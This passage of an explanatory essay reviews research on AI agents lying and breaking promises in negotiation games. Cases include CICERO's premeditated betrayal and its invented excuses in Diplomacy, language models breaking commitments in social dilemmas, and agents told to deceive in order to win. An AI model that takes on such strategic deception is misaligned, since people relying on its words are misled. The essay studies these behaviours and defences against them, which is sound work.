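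In the most serious case, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because CICERO planned the attack before making the promise.

In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to keep an area demilitarized, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, CICERO, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, CICERO said it had expected Russia to betray it. Park and colleagues also cite a false statement unrelated to the board. After a technical failure took CICERO offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

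Meta's researchers had described a narrower kind of honesty. Mike Lewis, a member of the team, had written that CICERO would never intentionally backstab. In the Reddit discussion, months before Park and colleagues published their paper, the team said that CICERO might change its mind after speaking but didn't intentionally mislead anyone. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, added that it had lied only "by accident", since each message reflected its plan at the time. When the press later reported the deceptions, Meta responded that its models were trained only to play Diplomacy, which doesn't address whether the messages were true.

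A change of plan could explain the attack on Russia and perhaps the broken demilitarized zone. But it can't easily explain the North Sea promise, and it can't explain why CICERO invented a girlfriend to excuse its absence. The intents contained only orders, so the honesty training would not have prevented that kind of lie.

CICERO's design suggests how it could have made the North Sea promise without any component built to plan lies. The filter that compared messages with the plan missed about a third of contradictions, and a promise to help if somebody else attacks may not clearly contradict any order. The filter for strategic value removed messages that would have put England on guard. Together, the filters could let through a false message that helped CICERO while blocking a true one that would have hurt its position. This is an inference from the design, and nobody has published a record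 of the planner's calculations for that turn.

The two sides also define deception differently. Park and colleagues count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of a goal other than the truth, whether or not it has intentions. By that definition, regularly abandoning promises without warning can be deception even if each promise was sincere. Meta's team judged CICERO by whether its messages matched its plan when it sent them.

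*We need to talk about Cicero*, a later forum post about the dispute, criticizes Meta's paper for not mentioning any misbehavior. That is a little too harsh, because Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that some messages contradicted CICERO's plans. However, they treat these messages as ordinary mistakes and describe none of the cases that Park's team later found. Park's team picked striking examples and didn't calculate how often CICERO deceived people.

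### Did CICERO win by talking?

Bakhtin and colleagues never tested a silent CICERO in the league. They expected a silent partner to frustrate people, who would then stop cooperating with it. In their 2024 study, Wongkamjan and colleagues examined the role of talk, first by having copies of CICERO play each other.

In 180 games, three copies of the agent could send messages and four could not. The three could write freely in a third of the games. In another third, only their messages about game actions got through, and in the rest, the system replaced their messages with random ones from old games. Allowing only messages about game actions worked best, adding an estimated 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

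Tactics clearly mattered more than talk in these games, but the estimate for talk is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.5 centers to a gain of 0.9, and an average player holds fewer than five centers. The copies also shared the same models, so they could predict one another's moves unusually well without talking. Talk might help more with human partners, whose plans are harder to guess.

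Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of CICERO in the remaining seats. The people knew they would face a program. Games usually lasted 14 turns, with ten minutes of negotiation for each. A copy of CICERO won 20 of the 24 games.

Since CICERO filled 99 of the 168 seats, it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. If people won the other four games, the win rate per seat was 20% for CICERO and 6% for people, a ratio of about 3.5. The gap in final center counts varied widely by country. CICERO averaged 7.9 centers as Austria, compared with 1.0 for people, but only 4.1 as Italy, compared with 3.9 for people.

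CICERO got these results despite being less persuasive than people. The researchers recorded each player's planned moves before negotiation and counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient adopted a suggested move that wasn't in the original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while CICERO succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts. People who tried to persuade CICERO succeeded 8.6% of the time. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of the researchers, attributes CICERO's success to tactics.

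### How often people and CICERO broke their word

Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program to extract promised moves from the messages in the same 24 games and compare them with the final orders. This comparison provides the rates that were missing from the dispute.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
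| People to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By this measure, people broke their word considerably more often per message than CICERO did. But CICERO sent about twice as many messages per player, and most messages contain no promise. On average, each copy of CICERO broke about 1.3 commitments per game, and each person broke about 1.4. CICERO therefore looks hardly more reliable per game, which is what matters to a player who might lose a center to a betrayal.

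Both figures are rough. When the researchers checked the detector, only 51% of the cases it flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. It also missed vaguer betrayals, such as agreeing to an alliance and then ignoring it. If it misread casual human writing more often than CICERO's messages, it would exaggerate the difference between humans and CICERO.

People also labeled their own lies, which made up about 5.3% of their messages to CICERO (273) and 2.0% of their messages to other people (45). Wongkamjan and colleagues think people lied more to CICERO because they believed it didn't hold grudges. The players were right about that, and it may be a weakness of an honest agent that never retaliates. They may also have felt less guilty about lying to a machine.

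CICERO got little credit for its honesty. Human players suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, but only 7.1% of each other's. They were also bad at spotting real lies. Only five of the 162 human messages they suspected were lies, and random guessing would have found about three. A player can't gain much from being honest if its partners can't recognize its honesty, particularly in games too short and anonymous for it to develop a reputation.

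### The strategic reason for lying rarely

In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop CICERO, gives a strategic reason for its honesty. Each lie makes the other player less likely to believe the next one, so lies only work if a player uses them sparingly. This argument supports being honest most of the time, but it doesn't rule out a lie that decides the game.

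Zijlstra also describes what CICERO did when it planned to attack a player. Its language model produced honest messages about the attack, but the filter for strategic value rejected them all, so CICERO sent nothing. On the next turn, it often apologized for not having seen the player's message in time and claimed that it would otherwise have changed its orders. The player often accepted this as an honest mistake and kept cooperating, unless CICERO had already used the same excuse on them.

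The silence was consistent with honesty as Meta defined it, but the excuse was false. CICERO had probably learned it from human games, in which players often make such excuses after a silence. Training an agent to describe its moves truthfully doesn't stop it from lying about why it failed to reply.

An agent can mislead people without words. Zijlstra once played Austria against Diplodocus, Meta's program for silent Diplomacy, which was playing Italy. Diplodocus repeatedly supported his units when they didn't need it, which he took as an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

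Goff makes a stronger claim for honesty in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*. He reports that CICERO "performs better when it doesn't lie", even when that means telling players it is attacking them. He also tells players when he is attacking them in his own games, because they are then more likely to believe him when he promises not to attack. He gives no figures, so readers can't tell how large CICERO's improvement was or which version he was comparing it with.

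No version of CICERO free to lie is known to have played the same opponents. The league therefore shows that a mostly honest agent can beat many people who are free to lie, but not whether honesty raised or lowered its score. A proper test would compare two versions with the same planner, only one of which could announce plans it didn't intend to carry out. It would also need far more than 40 games. If scores varied by about 25 percentage points from game to game, two averages over 40 games each would have to differ by about 11 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

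Data from games among people suggest that players lie sparingly. In 12 games collected by Peskov and colleagues for a 2020 study, players marked 842 of 17,289 messages (4.9%) as lies. At most 286 of these lies concerned specific moves. The low rate doesn't prove that honesty wins, because one well-timed lie may help a player more than many honest messages.

### Spotting a dangerous offer

Sanctions come too late for a player who has already lost a crucial center. An honest player would be safer if it could recognize a dangerous offer before accepting it. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CTRL-D, a detector built for this purpose that uses CICERO's estimates of how good each position is for each player.

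Suppose Red proposes a joint plan to Green. CTRL-D calculates three quantities:

- **Bait** is how much Green would gain by following the proposal instead of its own plan, if Red kept its promise.
- **Switch** is how much Green would lose if it followed the proposal and Red broke its promise.
- **Edge** is how much Red would gain from Green following the proposal if Red intended to break its promise.

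In a made-up example, Green's value is 0.15 under its own plan, 0.20 if both players follow the proposal, and 0.08 if Green follows it and Red attacks. The bait is 0.05 (0.20 − 0.15) and the switch is 0.12 (0.20 − 0.08). If Red planned to attack anyway, its value would be 0.17 against Green's original plan and 0.24 if Green followed the proposal, so the edge is 0.07. The offer is therefore attractive to Green, dangerous to Green if Red is lying, and useful to Red as a trick.

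This resembles the Conditional Deviator's calculation, but from the victim's side. CTRL-D uses the three values and the wording of the message to classify the message as deceptive or not. The wording may help, since Niculae and colleagues found in 2015 that Diplomacy players' language changes before a betrayal.

The researchers tested the detector on 1,000 messages from Peskov's games, 80 of which were lies:

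| Method | Share of flagged messages that were lies | Share of lies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Language model judging each message | 9.5% | 55.1% |

CTRL-D caught 19 of the 80 lies and raised one false alarm. The language model, a small version of Llama 3.1, flagged almost half of all the messages, and its accusations were hardly more accurate than random ones. Two-thirds of the lies that CTRL-D missed contained no specific proposal for it to evaluate. When CTRL-D was run on a larger collection of games that included CICERO, human reviewers confirmed 72.7% of the messages it flagged as lies.

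In the single false alarm, Germany kept its promise to Russia even though it could have profited from breaking it. CTRL-D measures how much a player could gain by breaking a promise, but this isn't enough to predict whether the player will do so. A cautious player who rejected every offer that the other side could profit from breaking would also turn away some honest partners. The cautious player might do better to ask for different terms, such as a joint move that leaves no home center undefended.

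Nobody has yet tested CTRL-D in live games, so it isn't clear whether its warnings would help people win. An opponent who knew about CTRL-D could avoid suspicion by keeping promises vague. But it doesn't need a record of broken promises, so a player can use it on a stranger's first offer.

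## Language models whose promises nobody enforces

Meta built CICERO specifically for Diplomacy, but general-purpose language models, like those behind chatbots, can now play the full game too. A single model writes the messages and chooses the orders, with no training in Diplomacy to keep or break its promises. Some of these models keep their promises more reliably than others, which raises the question of whether the reliable ones do worse.

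### Four models and their broken promises

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that turns the board into text, lists the legal orders and lets almost any language model play. In its benchmark, the model under test always plays France, and six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small open model, play the other countries. Each model plays 20 games that end in 1925 at the latest, with three rounds of messages before each set of orders.

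A model's score is the number of years it survives plus the number of supply centers it holds at the end. A winner also gets a point for every year left. The scores are consistent with counting years from 1900, so if France survives to 1925 with 14 centers, it gets 25 + 14 = 39. If it wins in 1915 with 18 centers, it gets 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

The researchers also tracked the promises of four models over 8 games each. One copy of GPT-4o read France's messages and picked out the promise it was most confident about. Another compared that promise with the orders France gave immediately afterwards.

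| Model | Promises broken | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.2% | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Qwen3 | about 44% | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral-Small | about 46% | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.2% | 40.6 ± 3.7 |

The two approximate rates are weighted averages of the rates for each kind of promise. The Qwen3 score applies only if the promise study used the larger of the two Qwen3 models in the benchmark.

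Kimi K2 broke about half its promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash about a third, yet Kimi K2 scored only 1.1 points more, roughly one supply center. The paper's margins of error appear to be 95% intervals, because treating them that way reproduces a p-value it gives for another pair of models. If so, the true gap could be anywhere from 3.5 points in Gemini's favor to 5.7 in Kimi K2's.

Across all four models, the correlation between break rate and score is about −0.1, close to zero, but four models are too few to establish a correlation or rule one out. Leaving out Kimi K2 changes it to −0.93, so that models that keep their promises seem to do better, while leaving out Gemini 2.5 Flash changes it to +0.73, which suggests the opposite. With four models, a correlation must be above 0.95 or below −0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

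### What the judges counted

To check the judging, the researchers had GPT-4o assess 50 messages at three randomness settings. The verdicts matched 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, from 0 for chance-level agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. A kappa of 0.5 implies that chance alone would have produced 68% agreement, because 84 is halfway between 68 and 100. The same model gave all the verdicts, so their agreement shows consistency but not accuracy, and consistently misreading a certain kind of message would raise the agreement rate.

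The break rates varied more between kinds of promise than between models:

| Kind of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Defense, such as non-aggression pacts | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| Joint attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| Support for another unit | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

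Duffy and colleagues suggest that models make promises they can easily keep, and break those that would most limit their freedom. But the broken promises may be harder to carry out. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing in particular, while a promise of support requires a legal order that matches the partner's move exactly. Some of the apparent betrayals must be mistakes, because the judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and the models had particular trouble with support orders.

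A clumsy model that breaks promises by mistake will also lose units and centers, so it will look both unreliable and weak even if none of its broken promises were attempts to deceive. This biases the comparison between promise-keeping and scores toward the conclusion that honesty improves results, whether or not it does.

The mix of promises also affects a model's overall rate of broken promises. Joint attacks made up 47.9% of Kimi K2's promises but only 25.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. If Gemini had made promises in Kimi K2's proportions and broken each kind as often as it did, its overall rate would have been about 40%. Roughly a third of the gap between the two models therefore comes from what they promised, and the rest from how often they broke similar promises.

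### o3 with and without talk

OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 41.2, and the other players stayed on good terms with it even as it grew. Kimi K2 scored almost as high but was much less popular with the other players. Duffy and colleagues had both models play the same benchmark without communication to test whether good relations were slowing o3 down by making it reluctant to take territory from its allies. o3 led Kimi K2 by 0.65 points with communication (p = 0.79) and by 3.1 points without it (p = 0.021).

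The result fits their guess that obligations were holding o3 back, but it is weak evidence. Calculating from the p-values gives a difference of about 2.5 points between the two leads, with a margin of about 5.5 either way, so it could easily be chance. The bigger lead in silence could also come from Kimi K2 playing worse rather than o3 playing better. And o3 was not one of the four models in the promise study, so there is no measurement of whether it honored its obligations.

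There is some reason to doubt that it did. In exhibition games that Alex Duffy ran earlier in 2025 for the online publication Every, o3 won by deceit. Every's *AI Diplomacy* describes a pool of 18 models, with seven in each game and each allowed to send up to five messages per negotiation phase. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* mentions dozens of games lasting up to 36 hours each. According to Xataka On's *A programmer had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI models play*, o3 kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns, while Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when this guaranteed its defeat.

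The benchmark data offer some support for the story about Claude. Most models rated the other powers as increasingly hostile as they gained centers, and Claude Opus 4 was the exception. But the exhibition games are still anecdotes, with no break rate for either model, and o3 may have won for reasons unrelated to lying. Every's *To improve LLMs, coach them like athletes in an arena* notes that o3's error rate barely rose as the board became crowded, while smaller models made many more mistakes. A player with that advantage might have won honestly. The popularity that Duffy and colleagues measured doesn't settle the question either, because a very honest player and a very good liar would both be popular.

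### Newer models

In September 2026, a user named sensho posted a comparison that reportedly shows that more skilled models lie more in most model families, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the strongest player without needing to lie. No known account describes the number of games, the prompts, the opponents or the rule for counting a lie, so the comparison is weak evidence.

GPT-6 Astra is able to lie, so if it does play honestly, there must be another reason. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a secret evil team must stop the good team from identifying its leader. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026) reports that over 386 games GPT-6 Astra finished 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. If these ratings work as in chess, the gap corresponds to winning about 92% of the time. The benchmark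 can't measure how much honesty would hurt a model's chances of winning, because the evil team has no honest way to play.

Diplomacy rankings of newer models mostly measure strength alone. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* puts Gemini 3 Pro first with 60%, followed by o3 and Grok 4 Fast with 58%, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 57%. Kimi K2 has 53%. Of the two models from the promise study, the more reliable one ranks higher here but lower in Duffy and colleagues' benchmark, which is another sign that their small difference in score meant little.

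### Private plans and public announcements

In Diplomacy, a researcher has to guess what a message promised and whether the player meant it. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this guesswork by using much simpler games. Five agents play ten rounds. In each round, an agent writes a private plan, announces an action, sees everyone's announcements and then chooses what to do. Afterwards it rates how much it trusts each of the others, and it sees these ratings again in the next round. Nothing enforces the announcements, and every agent is instructed to maximize its own outcome.

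A broken commitment counts as premeditated if the agent's private plan differed from what it announced. This test assumes that agents write down what they really intend, which they may not do.

The researchers tested three models in six games, with 20 runs of each combination. In the results below, all five agents are copies of the same model. Each cell gives the share of commitments broken, followed by the average payoff per round.

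| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7%; 2.00 | 26.7%; 2.00 | 98.4%; 2.99 |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3%; −0.88 | 36.6%; 0.71 | 98.6%; 0.01 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2%; 1.12 | 53.8%; 1.15 | 10.1%; 2.05 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2%; −0.73 | 61.9%; −1.39 | 65.7%; −0.38 |
| Public Goods | 25.5%; 5.15 | 19.8%; 5.59 | 87.6%; 5.38 |
| Weakest Link | 15.3%; 0.62 | 0.0%; 5.00 | 25.0%; 2.44 |

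How honest each model is depends on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke a commitment in Weakest Link, where each player's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. A player there gains nothing from a false promise. If everyone promises an effort of 5 and one player gives only 4, that player gets 4 instead of 5. But Claude broke 61.9% of its commitments in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where someone has to give up 1 point or everyone in the group loses 5.

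Agents that break their promises at similar rates can earn very different payoffs. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8, and a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each gets 5 − 2 = 3, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each gets 10 − 8 = 2. But one person who orders the expensive dish while the others order the cheap one gets 6.8. GPT-5.2 agents almost always announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and earned 2.00. Llama agents broke their word just as often, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99.

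Becoming more honest didn't always raise payoffs either. In Public Goods, each player starts a round with 5 tokens and may put some into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly all their commitments in the first round and at most 8% in the last. By then the GPT-5.2 agents averaged 5.03 points, so they were contributing almost nothing and openly announcing it. The Claude agents averaged 6.07, so they were contributing about two tokens each.

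In four of the six games, the model that broke the fewest commitments earned the most. In the other two, the top earner was the model that broke the most. But these payoffs don't measure how well a model competes against other models, because each agent played against copies of itself, and anything it gained by a trick came from those copies.

Many of the broken commitments were premeditated, including over 90% of those in the games with the most deception. But only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken commitments in the Volunteer's Dilemma were premeditated, so it usually seems to have changed its plan after hearing from the other players.

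### Who loses in mixed company

Shi and colleagues also mixed the models, which is a closer test of whether honest agents lose to dishonest ones. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 points to their 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 to their 2.62. It did worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. The researchers' explanation is that Llama treats announcements as commitments and orders the cheap dish when the others announce it, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk.

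The paper's deception rates don't fit the picture of this as a trusting, honest agent losing to liars. When Llama announced first among Claude agents, its deception rate was 55% and theirs was 14%. The payoffs imply that the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish and that Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time. Given their low deception rate, the Claude agents must mostly have announced that they would order the expensive dish. Llama lost less to the GPT-5.2 agents, even though their deception rate was much higher, at 79%. By the same calculation, it ordered the cheap dish in only about 31% of those rounds.

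Llama's losses therefore depended much more on how often it cooperated with players who didn't cooperate back than on how truthful either side was. It was like a player who always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that kept every promise but promised cooperation only to those who returned it would have avoided most of the loss.

When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played together, all of them ordered the expensive dish and received a payoff of 2.00. In groups with a Claude majority, both models began by announcing the cheap dish, but by the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive one. Their average trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, but their honesty did not change their payoffs.

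The gaps were largest in the Diner's Dilemma, where one player's restraint directly lowers another's bill, and Shi and colleagues warn against assuming the same losses in other games. Diplomacy is similar in that a player who leaves a border open directly helps the neighbor, but its players can also choose whom to deal with and attack those who cheat them.

### Why skill gets in the way

A comparison between models can show how often each one breaks its word and in what situations. It can't show what honesty costs, because models that differ in honesty also differ in skill. Suppose that breaking promises always lowers a player's chance of winning by three percentage points:

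| | Keeps promises | Breaks promises |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 13% | 10% |
| Strong model | 28% | 25% |

Suppose also that the weak models happen to keep their promises and the strong ones break them. An observer sees only the 13% and the 25%, and concludes that breaking promises adds 12 points. More games or more models wouldn't correct the error as long as the stronger models are the ones that break promises.

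Model size and lying don't have to go together, and whether they do depends on what one counts. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion to Shi and colleagues' work, experimenters told a model what it had announced and then asked what it would do. The average lying rate was 55.5% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest of three related models, 66.7% for GPT-5-mini and 63.9% for the full GPT-5. These models hadn't chosen their announcements, which may have made them less likely to keep them than promises of their own.

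O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, provide an even clearer example. They designed a war game similar to Risk, with four players, 12 territories and private negotiations in which nothing enforces a deal. Each player has a secret objective to conquer two particular regions, and the first to do so wins. The researchers compared people with a mixed group of six language models and with one of the strongest of those models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same 82 starting positions:

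| Player | Games won | Negotiations with a deceptive message | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed group of models | 22.0% | 20.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 31.2% | 77.7% |
| People | 41.5% | not measured | 65.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro won twice as often as the mixed group. It deceived more often and also kept more of its agreements in the same games. Counting only deceptive messages would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about whether dishonesty goes with strength from counting only kept agreements. The two results are compatible because a player can hide its objective or plans without promising anything, and still keep the promises it does make.

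### Changing honesty and leaving the model alone

As with CICERO, a proper test needs two versions of the same agent that differ only in honesty. O'Neill and colleagues came fairly close. They took agents from the mixed group, changed their instructions and had them play from 162 starting positions:

| Change to the agent | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Only one negotiating partner | 16.7% |
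| Bargain more aggressively | 30.9% |
| Ask for more support | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

The instruction to deceive raised the win rate by 10.5 percentage points. If each figure comes from one game per starting position, the margin of error is almost as large as the gain, but the effect is probably real. The experiment doesn't measure how honesty affects the win rate, because the unchanged agents already deceived in about a fifth of their negotiations and no agent had instructions never to deceive.

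The results of the other instructions weaken the case that lying was what helped. Agents told to bargain harder or ask for more support did nearly as well as those told to deceive, with a difference of about three games in 162. The unchanged agents were probably too accommodating. In 67.6% of the deals they closed, they accepted without making a counteroffer, and they promised support about six times as often per deal as people did. Almost any instruction to look after their own interests might have helped, including one that didn't make them less honest.

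Their opponents were also easy to deceive, because they had no warning about the deceiver and no memory of earlier games. In DeepMind's contract games, breaking promises stopped being an advantage once most players punished it.

Duffy and colleagues varied honesty in a smaller test. They set up a position in which every other country considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win the others over by a particular method, such as lying or apologizing sincerely. They measured only whether the other players, all copies of Mistral-Small, changed their stated opinion of Turkey. Lies worked 11% of the time, and both lies and sincere apologies did much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. The test lasted a single negotiation phase, so it ended before the other players could find out that they had believed a lie.

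Telling a model that it may lie doesn't mean that it will break promises. In the resource game from *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, where agents announce their attacks, permission to lie mainly led them to bluff or to name one target and attack another. They almost never promised peace and then attacked, so the instruction would be of little use for studying betrayal.

Researchers can also intervene in a model's internal activity. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a method that finds a pattern in that activity associated with honesty and selectively strengthens it while the model runs. In the hidden-role game Among Us, this reduced deception by the players whose role is to deceive, and the model remained coherent. In Diplomacy, such a method might produce two versions of one model that differ in honesty and little else, though the experimenter would have to check that the honest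 version still played equally well when players could not exchange messages.

Experiments also need to vary skill, because how much honesty hurts a player's results may depend on it. A strong player might win without lies where a weaker one needs them, as the claim about GPT-6 Astra suggests, or it might be better at choosing the one lie that decides a game. Skill is easy to vary by changing a model's instructions. When Duffy and colleagues gave Devstral-Small more aggressive instructions, with extra examples of support orders, it won 9 of 10 games as France, up from 3 of 10. An experimenter could fill in all four cells of the table above by combining weak and strong instructions with honest and dishonest ones.

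If dishonesty raised a player's chance of winning from 14.3% to 19.3%, such an experiment would need nearly 900 games with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing a model as France in 20 games cost Duffy and colleagues $15 for Mistral-Small and $250 for o3. At those prices, comparing two versions would cost about $1,300 with Mistral-Small and $22,000 with o3, and filling in all four cells would cost about twice as much.

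## Language models given contracts, mediators and reputations

A designer who can't make a language model honest can instead change the rules so that even a selfish model does better by cooperating. *CoopEval* compares four ways of doing this. Its experiments used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without its reasoning mode. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points and had it play every other model and copies of itself.

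One of the four games was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). The others were the Traveler's Dilemma, a price war between two sellers; the Trust Game, an investment game; and Public Goods, a three-player game about contributing to a common pool.

### Four devices in the Prisoner's Dilemma

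In the repeated games, the same two players have an 80% chance of playing another round after each one, and they can see the last three rounds. A player who defects against a cooperator immediately gains 1 point. If the partner then defects for at least three rounds, the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points, which is more than the player gained by defecting.

In the reputation setup, players change partners every round but can see each new partner's recent record. In the simpler version, the record covers only the partner's own games. The fuller version adds the games of the partner's earlier partners, which helps players tell a cheat from somebody who defected only to punish a cheat.

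With mediation, each player may let a neutral program, the mediator, choose its move, and both players know the program's plan in advance. A good plan is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does, much like the flexible lawyer in Kalai and colleagues' divorce example. A mediator that cooperated even when only one player delegated would fail for the same reason as an unconditional promise to cooperate.

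Contracts in these experiments attach payments to moves, as in the work of Christoffersen and colleagues, and take effect only if everyone signs. If the contract makes each player pay 2 points when the other cooperates, a signer ends up with 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperation the better move.

The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one and voted for every proposal it approved of, and the one with the most votes became available. A model could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

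### What the theorem promises

*CoopEval* proves a theorem that covers all four devices. Suppose a combination of moves gives every player more than some equilibrium of the original game does. With mediation or contracts, the players can then reach the payoffs of that combination in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The same holds for repetition and for the fuller version of reputation, as long as another round is likely enough. With the simpler reputation records, the proof gives only an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

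In the proof, everyone switches to *s* once somebody departs from *a*. This threat is credible because *s* is itself an equilibrium, so nobody gains by refusing to switch. For contracts, the proof uses a payment large enough to make playing one's part in *a* the best move whatever the others do.

Like the commitment folk theorem, this theorem allows bad equilibria, such as rejecting every contract and always defecting. In theory all four devices can support full cooperation, so an experiment is needed to show which of them language models can use.

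### How much the models cooperated

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperative move adds one point to the pair's total. The average payoff minus 1 therefore equals the share of cooperative moves, so a payoff of 1.77 means the models cooperated 77% of the time. To score all four games together, the researchers used a scale from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates.

| Device | Prisoner's Dilemma payoff | Payoff after selection | All four games | All four after selection |
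|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.00 | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 1.36 | not available | 23% | not available |
| Reputation, simpler record | 1.41 | not available | 32% | not available |
| Repetition | 1.77 | 1.98 | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 1.83 | 2.00 | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 1.84 | 2.00 | 80% | 100% |

Without a device such as a contract or mediator, the newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, which accounts for most of the overall 10% cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Contracts and mediation did equally well in that game, but contracts did better overall across the four games, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator.

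Most of the proposed contracts (81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 94% in Public Goods) made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. Because the models voted on the proposals, one good proposal was often enough for everybody.

Contracts can also move points from one player to another, and not every model protected its share well. In Public Goods, each player gets 1 point if all defect and 1.5 if all cooperate. With contracts, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.85, less than if everyone had defected. Claude's average is very uncertain (plus or minus 0.62), but the researchers also describe the model as sometimes too nice under contracts.

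### Why selection for selfishness helped

The researchers calculated the results after selection by starting with equal numbers of all six models and, over 1,000 steps, increasing the share of those that scored well against the current mixture. The models themselves did not learn, so the calculation describes users who keep switching to whichever model earns more.

Without a device, GPT-4o earned 0.72 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the other models earned between 1.06 and 1.28, partly at its expense. Selection eliminated GPT-4o and the little cooperation there was.

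With mediation, GPT-4o again did worst, earning 1.31 while the others earned between 1.75 and 2.08. This time it lost points by failing to delegate to the mediator. In some games, it identified delegation as the best choice in its reasoning but randomized anyway to stay unpredictable. Selection for higher earnings again favors the other models, but with a mediator it rewards their habit of cooperating through it.

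This is encouraging, but selection can only act on the behaviors these six models already have. None of them was specially trained to exploit mediators or draft one-sided contracts.

### Why changing partners caused trouble

The models cooperated 77% of the time when they kept the same partner, but only 41% or 36% of the time, depending on the version of the record, when they changed partners every round. Defection often began in the first round. In Public Goods and the Traveler's Dilemma, all the models except the two Gemini versions free-rode or undercut their partners in 50% to 100% of first rounds.

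The models also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. An agent in this population could therefore be punished for a bad record but had little reason to build a good one. Punishing a defector also put a defection on the punisher's own record, which could lead the next partner to punish the punisher.

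Cooperation was slightly lower with the fuller record, even though that record should have solved this last problem. The models may handle long histories badly, since they often did better when the researchers shortened the record. With the simpler record, cooperation fell from 54% to 41% to 32% as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 80% to 90%. A longer future should make a good reputation more valuable, so the models were probably not weighing their reputations the way the theorem assumes.

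Kramár and colleagues proposed that Diplomacy agents could carry reputations from one game to the next. These results suggest that this may be harder than it sounds, at least for language models that must read and interpret the record themselves.

### Promising to pay for a partner's move

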